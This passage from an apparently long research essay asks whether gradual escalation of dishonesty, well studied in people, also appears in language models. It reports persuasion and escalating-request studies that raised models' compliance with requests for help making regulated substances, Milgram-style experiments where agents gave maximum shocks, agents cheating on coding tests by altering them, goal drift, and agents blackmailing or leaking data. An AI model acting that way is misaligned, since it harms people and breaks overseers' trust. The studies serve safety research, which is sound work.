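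Nils Köbis and colleagues (2017) found the opposite pattern in four experiments on bribery. People were much more likely to offer a large bribe when they could do so straight away than when a small bribe came first. Participants played company bosses who competed for contracts and could bribe the public official who decided ties. Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption* describes two conditions that differ only in whether a small bribe comes before the large one. The small bribe, an invitation to a banquet, secured an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds. The large bribe, a holiday, secured it in all of them.

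Jewish Business News notes that the total cost was the same either way, so price does not explain the difference, and neither did participants' opinions of the bribes. In Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, Köbis suggests that people may prefer to get the benefits of corruption in a single act. They then have only one bribe to excuse, instead of facing the same moral question twice.

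But the result is compatible with a small bribe making the next one easier. The gradual route gives people two chances to refuse. Suppose 60% would offer the large bribe if it were the only option, 60% would offer the small one, and giving the small one raises the chance of going on to the large one to 80%. The share who reach the large bribe by steps is then

$$0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$$

which is less than the 60% who would offer it at once. An extra step can therefore reduce the number of people who do something seriously wrong even if it makes those who take it more willing to continue.

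This may also explain why Welsh and colleagues found the reverse. Everyone in their gradual group reached the last round whether or not they had cheated earlier, so refusing early did not remove the later temptation. Both arrangements occur in real organisations. An accountant who refuses to shift one payment may never hear about the larger fraud, while a salesperson who reports mileage honestly one month can still inflate it the next.

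Dishonesty may grow over a series of rounds for reasons other than earlier dishonesty. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) discusses the slippery slope alongside the cheat-at-the-end effect, in which people cheat more as their opportunities run out. Welsh and colleagues' comparison accounts for this effect because both groups faced the same last round. The two effects are harder to separate in a study that follows only one group over time.

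Some researchers also define the slippery slope too broadly. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen*, which investigates whether satisfaction with pay can eliminate the effect, defines it as a tendency to repeat and escalate unethical behaviour. But people can repeat unethical behaviour without being on a slippery slope. A manager who adds £20 to their expenses every month for ten years may have been willing to cheat by that amount from the start.

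The 2009 experiment is the only one of the four with a reported direct replication, and that replication failed. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) offers a rough guide to the others. It tested 274 findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, when all four appeared, and about half of the papers replicated. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports seven preregistered studies, concludes that effects in dishonesty research are probably smaller than the published figures. The evidence therefore gives some reason to believe that dishonesty can grow in steps, but not enough to say how often it does or by how much.

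### Cases that ended badly

Case histories show how people behave over years and among colleagues, which laboratory experiments leave out, but researchers usually choose them because they ended in disaster. Suppose that out of 1,000 firms, 900 tolerate minor breaches of their rules and 100 do not, and that 2% of each group end in scandal. Eighteen of the 20 scandals will have a history of minor breaches. Someone who studies only the scandals will see what looks like a gradual slide into wrongdoing in 90% of them, even though tolerating minor breaches made no difference to the risk.

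The space shuttle had anomalies in many of its parts on every mission, and NASA normally accepted them as part of flying an experimental vehicle. Most of those decisions are forgotten because no disaster followed. To learn whether the reasoning about the O-rings was unusually bad, a researcher would have to compare it with the reasoning about parts that never failed.

A second disaster strengthens the case only a little. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry because insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Investigators found that NASA had gradually come to accept foam strikes, much as it had accepted eroded rings. But both disasters involved the same agency, and both times people examined its reasoning because a crew had died. Vaughan also worked with the Columbia investigators, so they did not arrive at the comparison independently.

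Vaughan's study at least relied on documents that people wrote before they knew the outcome, whereas many other accounts rely on what offenders say afterwards. Bernard Madoff, who ran one of the largest investment frauds in history, told Vanity Fair that fraud begins with "taking a little bit, maybe a few hundred, a few thousand". That may be true, but a convicted fraudster has an obvious reason to prefer an account in which he slipped into crime gradually.

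VoiceTel is a useful exception because Jenkins and Delbridge did not choose it for how it turned out. They went there to study work in a high-quality call centre and learned about the lying only after they arrived. The company grew quickly, won awards and did nothing illegal. Its receptionists had got used to deceiving callers every day, and nothing in the study suggests that this led them to anything worse.

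## The view that models have learned the human tendencies

Language models learn from human writing, which contains traces of how people behave and much commentary on famous experiments. On the parahuman view, models have learned human responses to commitment, authority and consistency from that writing, and these responses can affect what a model does even if it feels nothing.

### How a model could acquire them

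Companies first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Meincke and colleagues point out that people in that writing defer to experts, return favours and follow through on commitments. Training favours learning these patterns because they help the model predict the text. For example, a model can better continue a story about someone who has just signed a petition if it has learned what such people tend to do next, and it can do this without any desire to look consistent itself.

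Companies then adjust the model using people's ratings of its replies, which favour those that seem polite, helpful and cooperative. Meincke and colleagues argue that this makes models behave more like a socially competent person, including in the tendency to give in to social pressure. Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests, so a harmful request from a friendly user can trigger both the tendency to cooperate and the tendency to refuse.

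Learning to predict people can even give a model a tendency that no person has. Suppose that half the characters in a collection of stories grant 80% of the favours others ask of them and the other half grant 20%, and that granting one favour never affects the next. A reader who knows nothing about a character should expect a yes half the time. Once the character has granted a favour, the chance of another yes is

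$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

because the character is probably one of the agreeable ones. A model trained on these stories would learn to make the same prediction. If an experimenter then wrote a yes into the model's own history, its chance of granting the next request could rise by 18 percentage points. Among the characters this pattern is only selection, but in the model the earlier yes really does raise later compliance. Effects in models could therefore be larger than the human effects they resemble.

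Some evidence suggests that models pick up social patterns in this way. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes research on how models handle human hierarchies. According to the research, realistic models may also reproduce the dangers of deference. Anvesh Rao Vijjini, one of the researchers, thinks models are copying the dynamics of real conversations.

If the parahuman view is right, details that affect people's behavior, such as whether an earlier act was voluntary, should affect models' behavior too. This is a stronger prediction than the widely accepted one that earlier text influences later text.

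### Persuasion and the commitment effect

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with objectionable requests 33.4% of the time without persuasion and 72.1% with it. They now describe the study as preliminary.

The 2026 study used three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason in text before they answer. The objectionable request was always for help making a regulated substance. Meincke and colleagues chose six substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused, since an effect is hard to detect in a model that always refuses or always complies. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt that did not. They then ran 500 conversations for every combination of model,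 substance and prompt, 126,000 in all. Another model graded the answers, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two human raters.

Average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of those increases were statistically significant. Commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83% when an easier related request came first. The average increase across the other six principles was about 12 percentage points, compared with 16 across all seven.

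These results are less general than they look from the number of conversations. Running a prompt thousands of times measures its effect precisely, but the study has only one pair of prompts for each principle. The control prompts show how much the wording matters. They all asked the same models for the same substances without using persuasion, yet average compliance with them ranged from 19% to 57%, a 38-point range that is slightly wider than the effect of commitment.

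The choice of baseline also matters here. The control for commitment was the bare request, with no earlier request before it, and the models complied 47% of the time. For four of the other six principles, compliance was below 47% even with persuasion. The prompts for those four put the request in a longer setting, which seems to have lowered compliance, and the persuasion then raised it again, but only partly. Comparing every prompt with the bare request would suggest that only three of the seven principles worked.

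Commitment is one of those three, so its effect holds up in this comparison. But its control had no earlier exchange, while the other controls roughly matched their paired prompts in length and context. The easier request also leaves a complete answer to a similar question in the context. That answer could serve as an example and make the model more likely to answer the harder request, even if it has learned nothing about keeping commitments.

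Interviewed in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), Meincke and Shapiro say that models are more likely to do something if a survey of people supports it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. This suggests that models don't respond to just any show of agreement in the context. They may have learned whose example people follow. Another possible explanation is that a survey of people is better evidence about what is acceptable.

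They also observe that models become much less compliant when they detect a persuasion tactic, as people often do. One model wrote in its reasoning that the user was "trying to butter me up". Copying human resentment would produce this reaction, but so would training a model to recognise manipulation.

The commitment result does not closely match the human findings. Model compliance rose by 36 points, which is large given that the same user made both requests with no delay. That arrangement lowered agreement among people in Chartrand and colleagues' experiment, though not in Reingen's.

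Meincke and colleagues also argue that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning, because persuasion worked on models that reason before answering. The effect was smaller than in the 2025 study, but the models and requests were also different. To find out what reasoning contributes, they would have to test the same model with reasoning on and off.

The experiments show that models, at least small ones from 2025, can behave the same way as people. They also give some evidence that a few of the same conditions affect that behaviour in both. Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they consider training on human text the most plausible explanation.

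### Essays that change stated opinions

If models have learned a human drive for consistency, arguing for a position should change the opinions they express afterwards. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested this on GPT-4o using the essay task from research on cognitive dissonance. Free choice matters in that task because people who volunteer to write the essay can't explain it by saying they were ordered to, so they have to find another reason.

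In the first of two experiments, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution, each in a separate conversation. After each essay, it answered four questions about Putin's leadership and his effect on Russia, with instructions to ignore the essay and give its true perceptions. Its ratings still moved a long way toward the position it had taken in the essays about Putin.

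The researchers recognised that this might only reflect the influence of earlier text on later text, which they called a context window effect. So they ran a second experiment with 900 conversations, in which they told GPT-4o either that it could freely choose which essay to write, though one kind would be more useful, or simply to write a particular one. They predicted that the choice would make no difference, since a machine presumably has no sense of itself as an agent. These are the average ratings of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall mean:

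| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| About the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Choice increased the gap between the favourable and unfavourable essays by about a third, from 1.76 to 2.32. Lehr and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it had a choice, but controlling for another model's ratings of the essays did not noticeably reduce the effect.

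About three-quarters of the gap appeared even when GPT-4o had no choice about what to write. According to the classic theory, people who write under orders should change their opinions little or not at all, so most of the gap doesn't fit the human pattern. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that ordinary context effects may operate alongside something more humanlike.

They also describe the effects as far larger than those in human experiments, but that comparison is misleading. Their measure divides the difference between two groups' average ratings by the spread of ratings within each group. Ratings of Putin vary much less across repeated runs of one model than across people, so the same change in average rating produces a larger effect in a model.

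GPT-4o behaved as the theory predicts people will, but the people in Vaidis and colleagues' replication did not. GPT-4o may have learned the effect from decades of textbooks that describe it. If so, it would be reproducing what psychologists have written about people, and the strength of an effect in models would be weak evidence of its strength in people.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that the result doesn't require anything like a self. They repeated the first experiment three times, varying who had written the essay. GPT-4o's ratings shifted toward the essay's position even when the user supplied the essay. People don't need to justify an essay that somebody else wrote, so this is strong evidence that the basic shift doesn't require self-justification.

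But Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their experiments do not explain the more interesting result, the effect of choice on the ratings. They argue that small changes in a prompt often have large and arbitrary effects on models, and that the wording about choice may be another example. That is possible, but an arbitrary effect would more likely push all the ratings in one direction, whereas choice made favourable ratings more favourable and unfavourable ones more unfavourable. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and they present new data that they say undermine the evidence for the objection.

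Both sides could be right if the model has learned how an observer interprets an essay. A reader will assume that someone who volunteered to praise Putin means it more than someone who was ordered to write the same words. A model predicting what the writer will say next can use the same clue. This would resemble self-perception as Bem described it, and it wouldn't require the model to have any discomfort to relieve.

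GPT-4o showed the same behaviour as the people in the classic studies, and one of the same conditions strengthened it. Lehr and colleagues do not claim to have identified the cause, but say the most likely explanation is "emergent mimicry". Rating a politician is also very different from forging a receipt. An agent that became more favourable towards backdating after doing it once might do it again, but these experiments measured only the opinions a model stated after writing a single essay.

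### Giving Milgram's task to models

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, ran an early language-model version of Milgram's experiment. They gave one of OpenAI's early GPT models a record of a session with a named participant, such as Ms. Wagner, and had it write what the participant did next at each of the 30 switches. A program then added the experimenter's response to the record. The participant went to the end in 75 of 100 simulated sessions, compared with 26 of 40 in Milgram's first study. The largest drop in obedience came at 300 volts, when the learner began pounding on the wall.

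The model was predicting how people would behave, so an accurate prediction would show a high rate of obedience. The experiment supports a premise of the parahuman view, that a model can reproduce a pattern of human obedience from text, but it doesn't show that the model itself would obey. The model's training text also almost certainly included accounts of Milgram's experiment. Aher and colleagues recognised this problem and wrote a new scenario with a similar structure, so that the model couldn't simply copy the famous result.

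Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa and colleagues put AI agents in the teacher's role. The agents included two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi, Ben-Zion said in an interview with Calcalist (*The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*). The researchers told the agents that a real student was in the next room and did not say that the experiment was a simulation. In 79% of 80 runs, the agent continued to 450 volts. Open models also gave the maximum shock in a similar experiment (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026, *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*).

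Although 79% is higher than Milgram's 65%, the difference could easily be due to chance with 80 runs and 40 people. A combined figure can also hide large differences between models. If there were four models with 20 runs each, three models could have obeyed in every run and the fourth in only 3, which would give 63 runs out of 80, or 79%. A firm choosing an agent would care far more about which model rarely obeyed than about the average.

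When some models refused on the grounds that they were AI systems, the researchers told them to imagine being human. This is defensible because a model that declines on the grounds that a machine can't take part in a psychology experiment has not made a moral objection, and its refusal is weak evidence about obedience. But the instruction also changes the model's task from deciding what it will do to predicting what a person in its place would do, and the best-known answer is that most people went to 450 volts. This makes those runs much more like the experiment by Aher and colleagues.

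The instruction also gave models that refused because they were AI another chance to obey, but nobody reminded obedient models that they were AI and gave them another chance to refuse. Suppose 20 of the 80 runs began with such a refusal, and 15 of those reached 450 volts after the instruction. Without it, 48 runs would have reached 450 volts, a rate of 60%. The true number might be much smaller, in which case the instruction hardly matters. Counting those runs separately would show how much it affected the rate, and telling every model to imagine being human from the start would at least treat them all alike.

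After the shocks, the researchers asked the agents to judge the morality of what they had done. The agents rated 450 volts as less moral than 300, and 300 as less moral than 15. Ben-Zion concludes that the agents understood they were doing wrong and did it anyway. The ratings show that the agents could rank the harms when asked, but not that this judgement affected their choice to press each switch, because nobody had asked for it then.

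A gap between judgement and conduct also appears in agents that have not been led through a series of small steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked confidential information when they had autonomy and conflicting goals. The same models did well on ordinary tests of safety and judgement. Obedience to an experimenter may be one case of a more general gap between judgement and conduct.

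The moral ratings could help to test self-justification if the researchers compared them with ratings from models that had given no shocks. A person who needs to justify giving 450 volts might come to see it as less bad, and GPT-4o's opinions of Putin moved towards the essays it had written. If agents react the same way, those that have just given the maximum shock should judge it more leniently than those that have only read about it. The fact that they still rank 450 volts below 300 doesn't show whether this has happened, because every rating could have become more lenient without changing the order.

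Ben-Zion's result supports an analogy between how models and people behave, though the runs in which a model had to imagine being human are weaker evidence. To show that the same conditions affect both, researchers would have to vary them as Milgram did, for example by having two fellow teachers refuse. They would also have to test whether the small steps contribute anything by asking for the maximum 450 volts at the start, since an agent that complies with that request doesn't need to be led up to it gradually.

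In another study that Ben-Zion mentions, agents were more likely to carry out a risky request if the user had earlier expressed severe emotional distress. This effect is hard to trace to human habits, because most people would become more careful after hearing that someone was in distress.

### Excuses that pass from one agent to another

In Ashforth and Anand's model of corruption, newcomers learn both a dishonest practice and the excuse that goes with it. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested a related theory from criminology, differential association theory, on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Under this theory, people learn to break rules from their associates, who also supply the justifications. The theory is hard to test in people because they choose their associates, but an experimenter can assign an AI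 agent's associates at random.

Ozer and colleagues formed 420 teams, each with three agents that ran on the same model and a fourth member that the researchers controlled. Every agent had a coding task with five automatic tests. One test contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating, either by changing the tests or by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. In the team's shared chat, the fourth member either admitted that it had cheated on a similar task and added that everyone did it, reported that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, or posted nothing.

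When the fourth member was silent, 62.9% of agents cheated. The rate rose to 66.2% when that member admitted cheating and fell to 55.7% when it gave an honest report. With 420 agents in each condition, 14 more cheated after the admission and 30 fewer after the honest report, so the good example had the larger effect.

Some models cheat almost always or almost never, whatever their companions do, so the averages understate the influence on the others. If companions influenced only two of the seven models, an overall rise of 3.3 percentage points would mean an average rise of nearly 12 points in those two. Ozer and colleagues found that companions affected only models whose behavior was not already settled.

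The excuse that cheating is normal also spread. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal when the fourth member had admitted cheating, compared with 3.4% when it was silent. Some presented it as the team's norm. This is close to what Ashforth and Anand describe in companies, and the random assignment rules out the possibility that dishonest agents had sought each other out. But the excuse was already in the agents' context, so they may have been repeating a phrase rather than adopting a justification. A stronger test would check whether agents that had picked up the excuse cheated more in a later task.

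Ozer and colleagues predicted these effects from a theory about people and registered the predictions before collecting data. That makes the experiment better evidence for shared conditions than a resemblance noticed afterwards. But one result went against the human theories. All the agents were told not to discuss their tasks with each other, and half the teams were also told that a human auditor would read the chat. The theories led the researchers to expect less forbidden talk in those teams, but they broke the rule about twice as often as the others. Mentioning the chat again may have reminded the agents that they could use it, or they may have treated the auditor as someone to inform about the faulty test.

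## The view that earlier actions in the context are enough

A simpler explanation than the parahuman view is that a record of earlier actions in the context makes similar actions more likely, whatever a person would do in the same position.

Supporters of both views can accept that earlier compliance reaches the model only as text in its context. They disagree about which features of that text matter. On the parahuman view, it should matter whether an earlier act was voluntary, as it did for GPT-4o's opinions of Putin. On the context view, the text need only show what sort of agent is acting, or contain a pattern that the model can extend.

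### How a record changes the next output

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the text in its context, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is therefore

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

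When an agent changes a date in a ledger, its command is a string of such tokens. The probability of the command depends on all the earlier text, including the agent's previous commands.

The first stage of training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This rewards the model for using earlier text as evidence about the writer. An assistant that has carried out five dubious requests is more likely to carry out a sixth than one that has refused five, and a model that ignored this would make worse predictions.

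Suppose a model has learned that agents come in two kinds, equally common. A compliant agent grants a small dubious request 95% of the time, and a cautious one grants it 60% of the time. For a larger request, the figures are 80% and 10%. If the larger request comes cold, the text gives no clue to the kind of agent, and the predicted chance of compliance is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

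Now suppose the record shows the agent granting five small requests. The probability that it is the compliant kind rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.95^5}{0.95^5 + 0.60^5} \approx 0.91$$

and the predicted chance that it will grant the larger request rises to

$$0.91 \times 0.8 + 0.09 \times 0.1 \approx 0.74$$

If the model complies as often as it predicts the agent would, five small steps raise its compliance by 29 percentage points. As with the story characters who grant or refuse favours, neither kind of agent becomes more willing with practice. Compliance rises only because the earlier steps make it clearer which kind of agent the model is continuing.

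The example also yields predictions that researchers could test. A single refusal should sharply lower the predicted chance of further compliance. If the agent grants five small requests and refuses a sixth, the probability that it is compliant drops to about 55%, and the predicted chance that it grants the larger request drops to 49%. The effect of further compliance should also level off. Ten granted requests raise the prediction to 79%, and no number can raise it above 80%, because that is how often a compliant agent says yes. If both kinds of agent would refuse to forge a receipt, a long record of small favours doesn't change the prediction for that request, and the receipt is a breakpoint. A real model has learned about more than two kinds of agent, though, and a long record of misconduct might be evidence of one that refuses nothing.

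No model carries out this calculation explicitly, and the example fits only the first stage of training. Later training rewards good results over likely text. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the tendency to continue the record remains after it, and the most carefully controlled ones are about mistakes.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task used a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to the total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

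All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, which had 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. When the researchers removed every error from the history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they added more errors to the history, which is a sign of self-conditioning.

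Using larger models solved only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of models' ability to learn a task from a few examples in the context, which is stronger in larger models. A model's own wrong answers can serve as examples too.

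Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. The researchers offer two possible reasons. First, these models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken the tendency to continue the text. Second, the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each addition afresh, and its reasoning did not refer to its earlier answers. Removing the history also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second reason but doesn't rule out the first. Asking a model to write out its steps or check its answers was not enough to remove the effect.

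Later work suggests that reasoning doesn't fully protect models from errors already in the context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on problems in maths, science, code and puzzles, with one or two wrong solutions already in the context. They told the models to check each solution before writing their own. On 13 hard problems from a 2025 maths competition, a single wrong solution lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 19%. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%. On ten problems from the 2024 competition, neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro changed by more than a percentage point.

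Telling the models outright that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong one than their solutions from a fresh start were, so the models had kept part of the method behind the answer they rejected.

These results are compatible with those of Sinha and colleagues. In the running-sum task, earlier answers concerned different additions, and a reasoning model could ignore them. Cheng and colleagues gave the models a failed attempt at the same problem and asked them to read it. An agent choosing its next action is often in a situation like the one Cheng and colleagues tested, because it has to read its record to know what it has done.

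Reasoning is also text, so it can add errors to the context as well as correct them. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) looks at models that repeat the same mistaken argument. It raises the possibility that a stronger model can fall into a loop when it takes over from a weaker one that has already looped several times.

The tendency to repeat a wrong answer can look stronger than it is. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), 18 models answered questions about videos as information arrived over several turns. They dropped a wrong answer 61.5% of the time after giving it once, but only 23.5% of the time after giving it four or more times in a row. Growing commitment could explain this, but so could difficulty, because harder questions also produce longer runs of wrong answers. The researchers warn that the figures mix the two. They also measured final accuracy on only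 the questions that the same model got right when it had all the information at once. It was 75.3% if the model had given no wrong answers along the way and 34.6% if it had given at least four. This restriction accounts for some of the differences in difficulty, though a question that is easy with all the information can still be misleading when the information arrives in parts.

The prompt can determine whether a model's earlier actions affect its later ones. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared models given their own earlier replies with models given the real controllers' replies. With short prompts, the two performed the same. With a much more detailed prompt, a model that had once given a bare acknowledgement became more likely to give another. In one case, a model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff. It produced the handoff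 correctly when the researchers restored the real controllers' replies.

Deleting an agent's earlier replies, as such findings might suggest, removes the record of its actions but leaves their effects outside the text. In ordinary conversations, deletion often does little harm. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models often did as well with one-sentence summaries of their earlier replies as with the full text.

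Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this directly. They stopped agents partway through 319 runs of a planning task, just after each had entered a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. They then measured the share of the next few entries that were correct at the end. Adding a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the record to show that the agent had entered the correct value, while leaving the wrong value in place, lowered the share from 50% to 44%.

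If models copied what they saw, the rewritten record should have helped, because it showed the correct value as the agent's own action. It may have done harm by suggesting that there was nothing left to fix. This result counts against the crudest version of the context view, in which a model repeats whatever its record contains, but it fits the version in the two-agent example, in which the model treats the record as evidence. However, the two edits differed in several ways besides whether they were true, such as whether the wrong value remained visible. Many runs also reached their step limit, so some of the gap may be due to models running out of steps before they finished.

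In a second experiment, the researchers used AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and office apps, and varied both whether an agent's action had taken effect and whether its record reported success. A report of success lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28% when the action had not taken effect, and raised it from 38% to 49% when it had. A false record of success misled the models much as it would mislead a person who took over the job.

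### Why a wrong sum differs from a harmful yes

None of these experiments measured stepwise compliance. A wrong sum is a failure at the task, but an agent that forges a receipt may complete its task without error. The requests in the running-sum task also never get worse, so the experiment can't show whether agreeing to earlier requests leads someone to accept one they would otherwise refuse.

Reasoning protects a model from its earlier mistakes in arithmetic because it can still get the right answer by looking up the number and adding it again. An earlier error in a sum is no evidence about the next number, so any influence it has is a fault. Whether to grant a doubtful request, however, is a matter of judgment, and earlier requests can be legitimate evidence about the person asking.

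There is some direct evidence that reasoning helps less with refusals than with errors. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that switching on reasoning in several open models left the decision to comply or refuse unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. The first few words of reasoning usually settled the decision, and later reasoning rarely reversed it. Where reasoning did change decisions, it mostly made a model more compliant or more cautious in general, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The models were small and the prompts did not come at the end of a long record, but the result is a reason not to assume that a method that reduces errors will also reduce compliance with harmful requests.

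Training could make the compliance effect weaker than the error effect, since each new harmful request can trigger a refusal whatever came before it, and nothing comparable stops a model from making arithmetic mistakes. Gradually escalating requests over several turns is a known way to get around models' safeguards, but its success doesn't show which mechanism is responsible.

### Agents that drift from their goals

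Research on goal drift is closer to compliance because it measures which goal an agent pursues instead of how well it calculates. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models from 2024 manage a simulated share portfolio. In some runs, the researchers instructed the agent to pursue profit for a while and then return to its main goal of reducing emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse most agents were at returning to the main goal.

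To test whether length was responsible, the researchers replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower on almost every measure. They then kept the users' messages but replaced all the agent's replies and actions with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random strings, and models that had drifted more in the original experiment tended to drift more here too.

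A wish to justify earlier choices can't explain this, because nobody could have a stake in a random string. But we may learn little about goals from the test, because an agent that keeps producing random strings can't buy or sell anything, and the researchers' measure counts that as drift. The experiment therefore shows that models may copy the form of their earlier replies, which is very different from adopting the aim behind them. Most of the correlations were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

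They also observe that when the goal stayed the same throughout and other people's messages urged the agent to abandon it, the agent could stay on course by repeating its early actions. If a record of bad actions makes more of them likely, a record of good actions should protect against them. The context view implies only that long runs tend to continue as they began, not that they go wrong.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models hardly drifted over 30 steps of pressure to abandon profit for the environment. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, generally moved further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to it. After a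 longer record in which the goal had changed partway, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps.

In that longer test, many models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the shares that GPT-4o mini had bought for the old goal. In a person, this might look like reluctance to give up on an investment. But these models had inherited the shares from another model, so they had no decision of their own to defend. They might have read the existing portfolio as a sign of what the fund wanted, or neglected the part of the task that nobody had prompted them to do.

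Another of their tests used the same model throughout. It pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. The researchers didn't announce the change, so the context now showed an agent that had ignored its instructions for 15 steps. This is close to the invented example, in which a record of misconduct makes further misconduct more likely. But messages from other people were also urging the agent towards profit in this phase, so the record wasn't the only influence.

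The effect depended heavily on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent ranked patients in an emergency department and was instructed to put insured patients first. Most of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini in this simulation recovered fully. The researchers think the simpler choices may have helped. A general tendency to continue the record should have appeared in both settings, so anyone who proposes one has to explain why a clear and easy task can override it.

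Agents can also drift for reasons unrelated to their earlier actions. When a context grows too long, many systems replace part of it with a summary, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that this can silently remove constraints. An agent that breaks a rule late in a run may no longer have the rule in its context. The survey also describes simulations in which models ran a vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop, and it rarely recovered. The collapses were not clearly related to how full the context was.

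### A Milgram experiment with 12 buttons

The experiment by Pihlakas and Dagohoy combines a growing record with a series of increasingly harmful requests. Each of 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, played the teacher. A program supplied fixed lines for the experimenter and the learner. After each wrong answer, the experimenter told the model to press the next of 12 buttons. The learner said "Ouch" at the fifth and sixth buttons, called the shock very painful at the seventh and eighth, begged to stop at the ninth and tenth, and gave no response at the eleventh.

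The model had to begin each reply by stating whether it pressed the button or refused, and could then add a comment. If it refused, the experimenter insisted, in stronger terms each time. He could do this five times in the whole run, and a sixth refusal ended it. The researchers varied three things:

- whether the model's comments stayed in its context or the program deleted them, leaving only the record of pressing and refusing
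- whether the experimenter's last attempt at persuasion was a threat to shut the model down or Milgram's line that it had no choice
- whether the program pressed every odd-numbered button on the model's behalf and recorded this as the model's own action

This gives eight conditions, each run 30 times per model, for a total of 2,640 runs. The first two columns of results below come from runs without threats or forced presses, and the last column covers all eight conditions.

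| Model | Final shocks in 30 runs, comments kept | Final shocks in 30 runs, comments deleted | Final shocks in all 240 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 28 | 29 | 230 |
| Gemma 3n | 15 | 30 | 202 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | 20 | 183 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 18 | 74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 7 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0 | 0 | 3 |
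| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
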